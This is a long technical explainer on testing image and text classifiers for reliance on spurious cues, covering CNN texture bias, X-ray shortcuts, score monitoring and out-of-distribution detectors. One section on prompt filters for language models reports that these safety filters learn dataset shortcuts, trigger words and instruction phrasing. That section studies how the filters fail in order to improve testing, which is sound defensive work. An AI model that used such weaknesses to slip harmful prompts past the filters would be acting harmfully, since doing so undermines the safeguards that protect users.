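Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape rather than its texture, leaving out answers that match neither. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks classified by texture more often than by shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the style of a random painting, its shape bias rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training data, not the network's design.

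Geirhos and colleagues also ran a control with a different kind of conflict image, in which they filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced on these images. They found the images harder to interpret, because a silhouette filled with texture doesn't cleanly separate shape from texture, and reported the control only in an appendix.

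### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to this method in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One is that the textures also carried colour and pieces of shape. A "bottle texture" made from a photograph of many bottles contains the outlines of bottles, so a network that classifies the image as a bottle may be using shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The categories that networks recognised best by texture in the 2018 images tended to be ones they also recognised well from shape alone.

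Burgert and colleagues also objected that the texture covered the whole image, including the background. CNNs combine evidence from every position, so the texture could influence the answer from a larger area. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by fading the background to white in six steps. They showed each network an image, a second with the same shape and a third with the same texture, and measured which of the two produced internal activity more similar to that of the first. Shape bias rose with every step in all the networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 went from 2% with the full background to slightly over 50% with none, and several other networks reached 70% to 80%.

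Matching shapes in those images also lined up exactly, which could have made them look alike to a network that only compared pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the shapes to random positions, the networks still favoured shape. But an untrained ResNet-50 also had a strong shape bias in the fading experiment, so a high score on this measure doesn't show that a network has learned to recognise shapes.

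The last objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore shape and choose the texture, and that group still showed a substantial shape bias. This doesn't answer the objection if that group used the same icons. Either way, the icons affect only the comparison with people, because they weren't part of the networks' input.

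Many of the images were also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 2018 images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but 0.29 on textures. If people can't agree on which texture an image shows, a network's failure to name the shape is weak evidence that it recognised the texture instead.

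The networks often named neither the shape nor the texture. When Kim and colleagues counted a CNN's top choice among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When they limited the choice to the benchmark's categories, it matched them in 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of 4/25, or 16%, with all the classes and 20/50, or 40%, with the limited set. Texture matches are more common either way, but the size of the bias depends heavily on which answers the tester allows.

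### Removing features instead

Burgert and colleagues then weakened one cue at a time in photographs of 16 kinds of object, instead of setting two cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

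The table shows each model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original images. The modern ResNet-50 has the same basic design as the standard one but was trained for longer on more varied images.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
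| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. They had chosen most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which could have made the networks look unusually robust. A check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes suggests that the selection did make them look more robust. In that check, average accuracy fell to 62% of normal when texture was weakened and to 24% when local shape was disrupted. But local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

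### Problems with the suppression test

Shuffled photographs are out-of-distribution too, so the worry about silhouettes and drawings applies to them. Shuffling also adds sharp edges where unrelated squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying them onto the unshuffled image. On an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% with full shuffling.

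They correctly concluded that the lines don't explain the whole loss, but the lines alone produced 46 of the 93 points lost. On a 4 × 4 grid, they produced 19 of 45. These shares are rough because the lines also hide a little of the object's shape and the two effects may not add up. For ConvNeXtV2 on the 8 × 8 grid, the lines accounted for only 9 of 65 points. Some of the older network's apparent reliance on local shape may therefore be sensitivity to unfamiliar lines. Modern training can also include images with pieces cut out, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could make a network more robust to shuffled squares.

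It is also hard to tell whether the edits were equally strong. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, published a direct reply on this point. A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing because it relies more on shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog. To separate the two, they described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the categories:

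*J* = scatter between categories ÷ scatter within categories

damage = 1 − *J*(edited images) ÷ *J*(original images)

A damage of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were altered. The researchers weakened texture by blurring the images and disrupted shape by warping them smoothly, which avoids the sharp edges created by shuffling squares of an image. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

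This result reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but it has weaknesses. Blurring also softens outlines. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the blur they tested preserved 66% of shape information, compared with 80% for the filter they chose for their main experiment. A smooth warp may leave much of the local shape intact. The damage score depends on what the hand-designed measurements detect, which may differ from what a network or a person could still use. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, models and images they tested.

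Another rough way to compare the edits is by how much they reduced people's accuracy. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost about 2% of their accuracy when texture was weakened and about 4% when global shape was disrupted. The standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% and 17% on the same edits. People lost 24% when local shape was disrupted, so that was probably a much stronger edit. On the two edits that people found about equally easy, the standard ResNet-50 doesn't clearly rely more on texture or global shape. This comparison is imperfect, though, because people rely heavily on shape themselves.

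Newer work has not settled whether CNNs prefer texture to shape. Kim and colleagues built a new set of images, each showing a single clear shape or texture, and ranked the right answer among all 1,000 classes. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, an ordinary ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. But they chose categories that both people and networks recognised easily and balanced the two cues, so a score near 0.5 may partly reflect those choices. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, still treats a strong texture bias in CNNs as established and proposes a network design to reduce it.

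The general ranking may matter little for a deployed classifier. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of image, the networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied heavily on texture, and most of those trained on medical images relied heavily on colour, so a hospital can't infer from ImageNet results what its own classifier uses.

### Preference and dependence

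Part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. A conflict test measures *preference*, which is the cue the classifier follows when two cues disagree. A suppression test measures *dependence*, which is how much accuracy the classifier loses when a cue is missing. Preference and dependence can differ greatly in the same classifier. The two-cue classifier from the first section follows the background in every conflict, but removing the background only lowers its accuracy from 95% to 90%, because it can still use the other cue.

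The tester needs to know the classifier's preference if the cue may point to the wrong answer, as it would for a patient who has a chest drain but no collapsed lung. Dependence matters if the cue may disappear, for example because the hospital stops putting "urgent" stamps on its images.

A classifier's preference for one cue over the other also doesn't show how well it uses either. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that names them 80% and 20% of the time. A developer could therefore raise a model's shape bias just by making it worse at recognising textures.

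*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that this happens. The researchers generated pairs of images by arranging the same 16 square patches in two ways, so that one image shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. Local texture is the same in both, and a model gets credit only if it identifies both. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. Training on restyled images, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to raise shape bias, had little or no effect on this score.

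Two models with similar ImageNet accuracy (about 75% and 76%) identified 78% and 24% of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues also checked whether models could identify the pairs from the joins between patches, by testing a network that can only use small areas of the image. Some of those areas cross the joins, but the network scored close to chance.

### How to test each explanation

A finding is much more reliable if it holds on two kinds of input with different flaws. Suppose the hospital's classifier reports more collapsed lungs when the tester pastes a chest drain into an X-ray. The pasted edges could be responsible. Archive X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung have no pasted edges, though more of them may come from portable machines. If the classifier makes the same error on both kinds of X-ray, neither pasted edges nor portable machines alone can explain both results.

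A second method doesn't help rule out another explanation if it has the same flaw as the first. For example, covering part of an image with a grey rectangle instead of a black one still leaves a visible patch. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), generated edits suggested that a model for predicting age relied on glasses, so the researchers used a separate image editor to add glasses to a sample of portraits. The predicted age rose by 7 years on average. This supports the explanation, but both methods generate images, so real photographs of the same people with and without glasses would be a stronger check.

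The tester can also look for each explanation separately. The table uses the chest drain as the example.

| Other explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the edit | Add the drain to some images and remove it from others | The score moves in the same direction both times |
| Cue too prominent | Vary the drain's width and brightness in steps | The effect appears only beyond the range found in real X-rays |
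| Other features changed | Make each accompanying change without the drain | The accompanying change has the same effect alone |
| Ambiguous answer | Have radiologists label the images without knowing the purpose | The effect disappears on images where they agree |
| General fragility | Make unrelated edits that look equally strange | Unrelated edits change the answer as often |

The test for traces also gives a rough estimate of their size. Suppose that adding a drain changes the probability of "collapsed lung" by *a* on average, and removing one changes it by *b*. If the drain's own effect is *r* and the traces add *t* each time, then *a* = *r* + *t* and *b* = −*r* + *t*, which gives:

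*r* = (*a* − *b*)/2 and *t* = (*a* + *b*)/2

If adding a drain raises the probability by 10 points and removing one lowers it by 6, the drain itself raises it by 8 points and the editing traces raise it by 2. This assumes that the traces of both edits have the same effect and that the drain matters equally in both groups of images. The traces of pasting and inpainting may well have different effects, so the tester should still run a placebo for each.

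#### Features that change together

Generative editors are especially likely to change several features at once, because they learn which features occur together in their training data. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that even minor text-guided edits can cause unintended changes for this reason. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an existing method for making faces look older put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards were correlated with age among the men in the data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits that changed hair colour and gender together.

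If the classifier and the image editor learned from similar data, they may have picked up the same correlations, so an edit meant to change age could also add the feature that the classifier uses. A tester who sees an effect of "age" should add only the editor's dark, beard-like patches to young faces. If the score changes as much as it did with the full edit, the classifier is probably responding to something like a beard rather than to age.

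#### Fragility

Blacking out parts of an image can greatly change a classifier's predictions for reasons unrelated to what those parts showed. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first.

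Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, was much more stable when they left patches out instead of blacking them out. Leaving patches out requires access to the model's internals. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with missing squares also helped, but the retrained network is not the classifier the tester set out to examine.

When a classifier has many classes, the wrong label it chooses helps show whether it relies on a spurious feature. A classifier that relies on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds should label an image of a feeder "hummingbird" rather than an unrelated class such as "maze". With two classes, only one wrong label is possible, so an error caused by the unusual input may look the same as one caused by the spurious feature. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong,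 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumour". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

They measure this kind of bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random masking. If *p* is a class's share of predictions on the original images and *q* its share on the masked ones, then:

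missingness bias = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose a classifier labels half of the original scans "tumour" but only 20% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19, where 0 would mean no overall shift. Like the net effect, this measure misses label changes that cancel out, so the tester should also report the flip rate under random masking.

Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the classifier's output scores. It fits a linear adjustment that brings predictions on masked images as close as possible to those on the originals. When testing for reliance on a suspected cue, the tester should fit this adjustment on randomly masked images. Fitting it on images with the cue masked would teach it to undo the effect of removing the cue, which could hide the classifier's reliance on it.

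## Testing classifiers that are already in service

A hospital that has bought its X-ray classifier can still test it by pasting chest drains into images and comparing the results before and after. But the results also depend on the software that crops and resizes each image and on the threshold that turns the score into a label, and an update may change the classifier or either of these. The hospital also gets the correct labels late, and never gets them for many patients.

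### Labels, thresholds and preprocessing

Some products return a score, so a tester can use the measures described earlier without much change. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) tests one such product, version 3.1.4.4 of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on children. The developer had trained this commercial tool on 262,445 X-rays of adults. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, such as a collapsed lung.

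Some systems return only a label, so the tester sees an effect only when it moves the score across the threshold. Suppose a chest drain raises the log-odds of "collapsed lung" by 0.5. That raises one patient's probability from 48% to 60% and another's from 10% to 15%. A threshold of 50% changes the label only for the first patient, and a threshold of 12% only for the second. The share of labels that change therefore depends on the threshold, so the tester should record the threshold with the result and repeat the test if the hospital changes it.

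If the classifier returns only labels, it helps to include images close to the threshold. An image is probably close if a slight crop or brightness adjustment changes its label. The tester should report results for these images separately, since they overstate how often the cue changes labels in ordinary use. Their labels also change easily for reasons unrelated to the cue, so they need a placebo edit even more than other images do.

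Preprocessing can remove the feature under test. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a study of classifiers that screen text for harmful content, the test software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so 200 of the 300 long examples lost the passage they were meant to test. Cropping could likewise cut an "urgent" stamp off the edge of an X-ray, and the tester might conclude that the classifier ignores stamps. Moving the stamp further into the image would reveal the mistake. Test inputs should also enter the system by the same route as real ones, because a separate testing interface may prepare them differently.

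### Rerunning a fixed test set

A tester should keep a fixed set of ordinary inputs, conflict inputs, and matched pairs with their placebo edits, and rerun it after every update. Because the inputs stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the system.

Running part of the set on a schedule also helps to detect unannounced updates. If an update changes the label of 1% of inputs like those in the set, the chance that at least one of 300 labels changes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Some systems give slightly different outputs for the same input each time, so the tester first needs to run the set twice on the same version to see how much the results vary by chance.

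In the earlier invented example, adding a drain to 400 X-rays moved 46 into "collapsed lung" and 6 out of it, a net effect of 10.0 percentage points. Suppose that after an update it moves 24 in and 8 out, a net effect of 4.0 points. The standard errors are 1.73 and 1.40 points. If the two versions' responses to the drain were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(1.73² + 1.40²) = 2.23 points

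The effect has therefore fallen by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.4. The same images tend to flip in both versions, so an interval calculated from the paired results would usually be narrower.

A fall like this can occur because the vendor raised the threshold, even if the classifier relies on drains as much as before. The tester should check how many unedited X-rays each version labels "collapsed lung". If the number has dropped from 100 to 60, a higher threshold is a likely explanation, and the new version may also be missing more patients. The vendor may instead have trained the new version on the test images, which can happen even with a private set if the vendor stores and reuses the images customers submit.

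### When the right answers are missing

The fixed set shows how the classifier behaves on known inputs. To learn how often a cue causes errors among current patients, the hospital needs correct labels for their X-rays, and the classifier can influence which patients' X-rays get those labels.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a commercial chest X-ray system with an emergency physician. The researchers used one unchanged version of the system at the manufacturer's threshold and judged both against CT scans taken within four hours. They warn that doctors may have seen the system's output before deciding whether to order a CT scan.

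Suppose a classifier detects 60 of 100 collapsed lungs. Doctors order CT scans for 90% of the cases it detects and 30% of those it misses, which confirms 54 and 12 cases respectively. The classifier then appears to detect 54 of 66 cases, or 82%, when its true detection rate is 60%. If most of the patients it misses have no chest drain, most of the errors that would suggest it relies on drains also go unconfirmed.

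The hospital can avoid this by having radiologists label a random sample of X-rays, regardless of the classifier's output. But when only 20 in 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, a random sample contains few useful cases. It is more efficient to oversample the groups in which the suspected cue is likely to mislead the classifier, then weight the results by how common each group is.

### Monitoring the scores

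Monitoring needs no labels. Leong compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

*D* = the largest value of |F_recent(*x*) − F_reference(*x*)|

F(*x*) is the share of scores that are no higher than *x*. If 90% of the reference scores are 0.2 or lower but only 60% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.3. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing had changed, recorded the highest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

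The main experiment used four classifiers. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one of five other kinds, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or prompts in mixed languages. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream without the change. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 13.2% of runs had false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

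These changes were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful, and a working safety classifier should score harmful prompts higher. Leong says that the experiment measures detection of a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. An alarm could mean that the classifier is failing or that it is responding correctly to an increase in harmful prompts. Rerunning the fixed test set helps narrow down the cause. If its results have changed, something in the system has changed. Otherwise, the incoming inputs have probably changed.

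The monitor can also raise false alarms when harmless prompts are more varied. When these prompts came from five sources, including programming questions and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Before this test, Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

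A score monitor can miss the failure of a spurious cue. In the earlier hospital example, 38 of every 1,000 X-rays carry an "urgent" stamp, 18 with a collapsed lung and 20 without. Suppose the classifier relies entirely on the stamp and the hospital stops stamping X-rays. The classifier would miss those 18 collapsed lungs, but at most 3.8% of scores would change, so *D* would rise by at most 0.038. By comparison, one of Leong's alarm levels was 0.187. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected 80% of cases only when about 20% of the traffic had changed.

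Methods that add up small deviations over time are more sensitive. One of them, CUSUM, detected a 4% change in the same simulation after about 930 prompts. But on mixed traffic, its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

Monitoring the cue itself is much easier. If 3.8% of X-rays normally have a stamp, 200 in a row without one would happen by chance about 4 times in 10,000. A tester who has found that the classifier relies on a cue should therefore count how often the cue appears and, if labels are available, how often it appears without its usual label.

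### Chest X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that they could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation tools to examine such systems and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers assembled the training data, which they call a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. Later work by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that differences in sharpness and contrast separated COVID-19 images from the others in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

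*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the patient's position as another example of a shortcut and names shortcut learning as a major reason so few models from that period were fit for clinical use.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at another hospital does not rule out shortcuts. If both hospitals share the practices that link a spurious cue to the label, a classifier that relies on the cue will score as well at the second hospital as it did on ordinary held-out data. Testing at another hospital exposes the shortcut only if the cue and the label are related differently there, and a tester may not know in advance whether they are.

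Testers can edit the cue in an image instead of relying on differences between hospitals. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an audit of research classifiers that used this method. In the classifiers' training data, the view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken) was correlated with the label to varying degrees. A generative model redrew each test image as if it had been taken from the other view. This edit changed a larger share of predictions when the correlation was stronger, while the share changed by a random control edit stayed flat. Ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal the problem. The audit needed only the classifiers' predictions, so a hospital could try the same test on a product it has bought.

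Recent studies of commercial products mostly count errors on unedited images. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) tests three products on health-screening images. All three found more suspected lung cancers than the human first readers, but they made 0.065 to 0.147 false detections per examination, compared with 0.002 for the readers. Allowing for rounding, that is at least 26 times as many.

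The causes of false detections can suggest features to test. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (2025) reports causes including shadows from nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on. A nipple can look like a small tumour on an X-ray, so the classifier may be using the right kind of evidence but getting the wrong result. These shadows are therefore probably not spurious features in the sense used here.

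Calcifications, small deposits of calcium in the breast, are a better candidate for a feature that the system weights too heavily. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews routine screening mammograms that had received high AI risk scores. Calcifications with no other finding were the most common result, although radiologists typically rated them as low suspicion. But the radiologists knew which women had cancer, which may have affected their ratings. To find out whether the system gives calcifications too much weight, a tester would have to add or remove them in matched images and compare the change in score with how strongly they actually indicate cancer.

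### Filters for prompts to language models

Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to label each prompt as harmless or malicious. Malicious prompts may request harmful content or contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. Developers usually train a filter on several public datasets combined, which differ in format and subject as well as in how harmful their prompts are.

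Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a filter could label many prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. The filters were probes that used a language model's internal activity. Fomin measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

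A filter based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Fomin then merged two closely related datasets and tested the filter on each dataset after training it on the others. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For filters based on three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one dataset and 25.4 points on another.

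This drop alone does not show that the filters used shortcuts, because a new dataset may also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using components that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from Llama's activations. That makes a shortcut possible, but the earlier experiments with probes showed that a classifier does not always use the information that can be read from activations.

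Fomin also checked which components the filter itself gave weight to. If *w* is a component's weight in the full filter and *w*₋ᵢ its weight after retraining without dataset *i*, then:

retention = the lowest value of *w*₋ᵢ/*w* over all datasets

A retention near 1 means that the weight hardly depends on any single dataset. Fomin counted components with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 components with the largest weights for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Llama's share from 14% to 56%.

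A component can also have low retention without being a real shortcut. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut components depended on Mosscap, a dataset about extracting a protected password. A component that recognised attempts to obtain a password would be real evidence of an attack, but its weight could still fall sharply if the one dataset with many examples were removed. Removing all 14 components lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other components compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The percentages are therefore a rough count of candidates to test.

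*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such filters learn surface patterns. Methods that only count short sequences of words detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did, so a high score on those tests does not require understanding what makes a prompt harmful. Controlled experiments then showed that the probes had learned particular trigger words and the phrasing typical of instructions.

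A tester can't retrain a deployed filter with one of its training datasets left out, but can write the same harmless requests as plain messages, emails and blocks of code, then compare how often the filter flags each format. Fomin's results suggest that email is worth testing. When Llama-3.1-8B acted as the filter under one set of instructions, it flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset and 40.6% of harmless prompts in another. Those datasets differ in content as well as format, whereas versions of the same request would differ only in format.

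#### False alarms from suspicious words

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts in three groups, containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injections, so every prompt a filter flags is a false alarm. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used NotInject to compare eight filters, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. Their percentages imply 113 prompts in each group. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

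| Filter | False alarms, one word | Two words | Three words | Rate with three words | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10.6% | 6.2–17.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.5% | 1.4–8.7% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.7% | 0.9–7.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.7% | 0.9–7.5% |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.5–6.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.2–4.8% |
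| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–3.3% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–3.3% |

Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.77% with one suspicious word to 10.62% with three. The difference is 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 16.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Lek and colleagues say that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also became more defensive as the number of words increased, but the evidence for this is weak. Qwen3Guard's rise from 0 to 4 false alarms has a *p*-value of 0.12, and WildGuard's rise is smaller still. A filter with no false alarms in a group could still have a true rate as high as about 3% for that group.

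The groups contain different prompts, so the prompts with three suspicious words may also be longer or more unusual than the others. A matched test would start with one harmless prompt, add the suspicious words one at a time, and, as a control, add neutral words to a copy of the same prompt.

A low false-alarm rate is also useful only if the filter detects harmful prompts, because a filter that flagged nothing would have no false alarms. On PHTest, which contains harmless questions such as how to kill a mosquito, the largest of the three ShieldGemma models that Lek and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 2.0%, LLaDA-Guard 12.1%, WildGuard 23.0% and the smaller of two Granite models 72.1%. On other safety benchmarks, two of the three ShieldGemma models had average F1 scores of about 35 out of 100, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter finds with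 the share of its alarms that are correct.

Some filters also check a language model's replies, and they should then judge the reply regardless of what the user asked. In their most direct test of reliance on spurious features, the researchers paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Switching from the safe prompt to the unsafe one raised the share of replies that Qwen3Guard flagged by 42.4 percentage points. The increase was 30.8 points for WildGuard, 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard and 0 for ShieldGemma, which uses a separate template for judging replies. Because the replies were identical in both cases, the results show that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard rely heavily on the prompt and could block a model's correct refusal of a harmful request.

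### Detectors that reject unfamiliar inputs

Some systems include a detector meant to recognise out-of-distribution inputs and send them to a person. It gives each input a familiarity score and rejects those below a threshold, which developers often set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. The score is often the classifier's own confidence, which can be misleading if the classifier relies on a spurious cue.

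The two-cue example shows why. The classifier's score is ±5.14 when the cues agree and ±0.75 when they disagree, which happens on 14% of ordinary inputs. To accept 95% of ordinary inputs, the detector must accept scores as weak as ±0.75. It therefore always accepts a cue-only input, which scores 2.94, and rates it as more familiar than the ordinary inputs whose cues disagree. It rejects an input with neither cue, which scores 0.

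In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Ming, Yin and Li tested classifiers trained on Waterbirds with landscapes that contained the background cue but no birds. When bird and background were unrelated in training, a detector based on the classifier's outputs accepted 59.9% of the landscapes as in-distribution. When 90% of the training birds were on the matching background, it accepted 74.4%. The results varied by about 12 points between runs, so this rise is weak evidence on its own, but the researchers found similar trends on other datasets. The classifier also labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "water bird", as would be expected if it relied on the background.

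The stronger correlation also made unrelated pictures, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, harder to reject. The detector accepted 19% of them without the correlation and 51% with it. Landscapes were the hardest to reject in both cases. A different detector measured how far an image's internal features were from those of the training classes. When 70% of the birds were on the matching background, it accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures but 69.4% of the landscapes.

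*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPROD, a detector for cue-only inputs. SPROD averages the internal features of each class's training images to make a prototype, then uses the prototypes to classify the same images. The images it misclassifies probably share a cue with the wrong class, so it gives them separate prototypes. It then reassigns every image to the nearest prototype of its class and recalculates the averages. The closer a new input is to its nearest prototype, the more familiar SPROD considers it. Splitting the classes keeps the most common background from dominating a class's average.

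Across five sets of cue-only images, SPROD accepted 49.1% on average, compared with 58.4% for the best of 11 other methods and 88.4% for the classifier's confidence. On individual sets, it accepted 4.7% of the Waterbirds landscapes, 58.0% of the images in Spurious ImageNet, and 93.7% of the pictures of bald men in a hair-colour task where grey hair was correlated with being male. Training the underlying network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, so a detector built on a general-purpose network may work better than one built on the deployed classifier.

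Detectors can also miss unfamiliar objects that were never correlated with a label. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. Most were better at detecting an object if it resembled the part of the image that the classifier uses. For a skin-lesion classifier trained on images without ink, one distance-based detector had a 31.5% higher AUC for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. The gap also appeared when the researchers recoloured the same printed colour charts, so it did not come from differences between the original images. Although black ink was harder to detect, it lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 points.

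They then tested whether the classifier's task was responsible. One group of classifiers was trained to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright. For these classifiers, the detector was better at detecting bright squares added to the image than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the images and trained new classifiers, the detector became better at detecting dark squares.

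If the system includes a detector, the tester should count rejections as a separate outcome. Suppose 100 X-rays show a chest drain but no collapsed lung, and the system rejects 10, labels 30 "collapsed lung" and labels 60 correctly. Counting the rejections as correct would give an error rate of 30%, but the rate among accepted images is 33%. The tester should also run ordinary X-rays and placebo edits, such as pasted wires, through the detector. If it rejects pasted wires as often as pasted drains, it is probably responding to the pasting and would not reject a real X-ray of a patient with a drain.

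## How this testing compares with red-teaming, explanation tools and audits

A feature test shows whether a specific cue changes a classifier's output, and by how much. Red-teamers instead look for any input that makes the system fail, whatever the cause. Explanation tools show which parts of an input, or which concepts, a model seems to respond to. Auditors check a system against a stated standard, such as a limit on the difference in error rates between groups.

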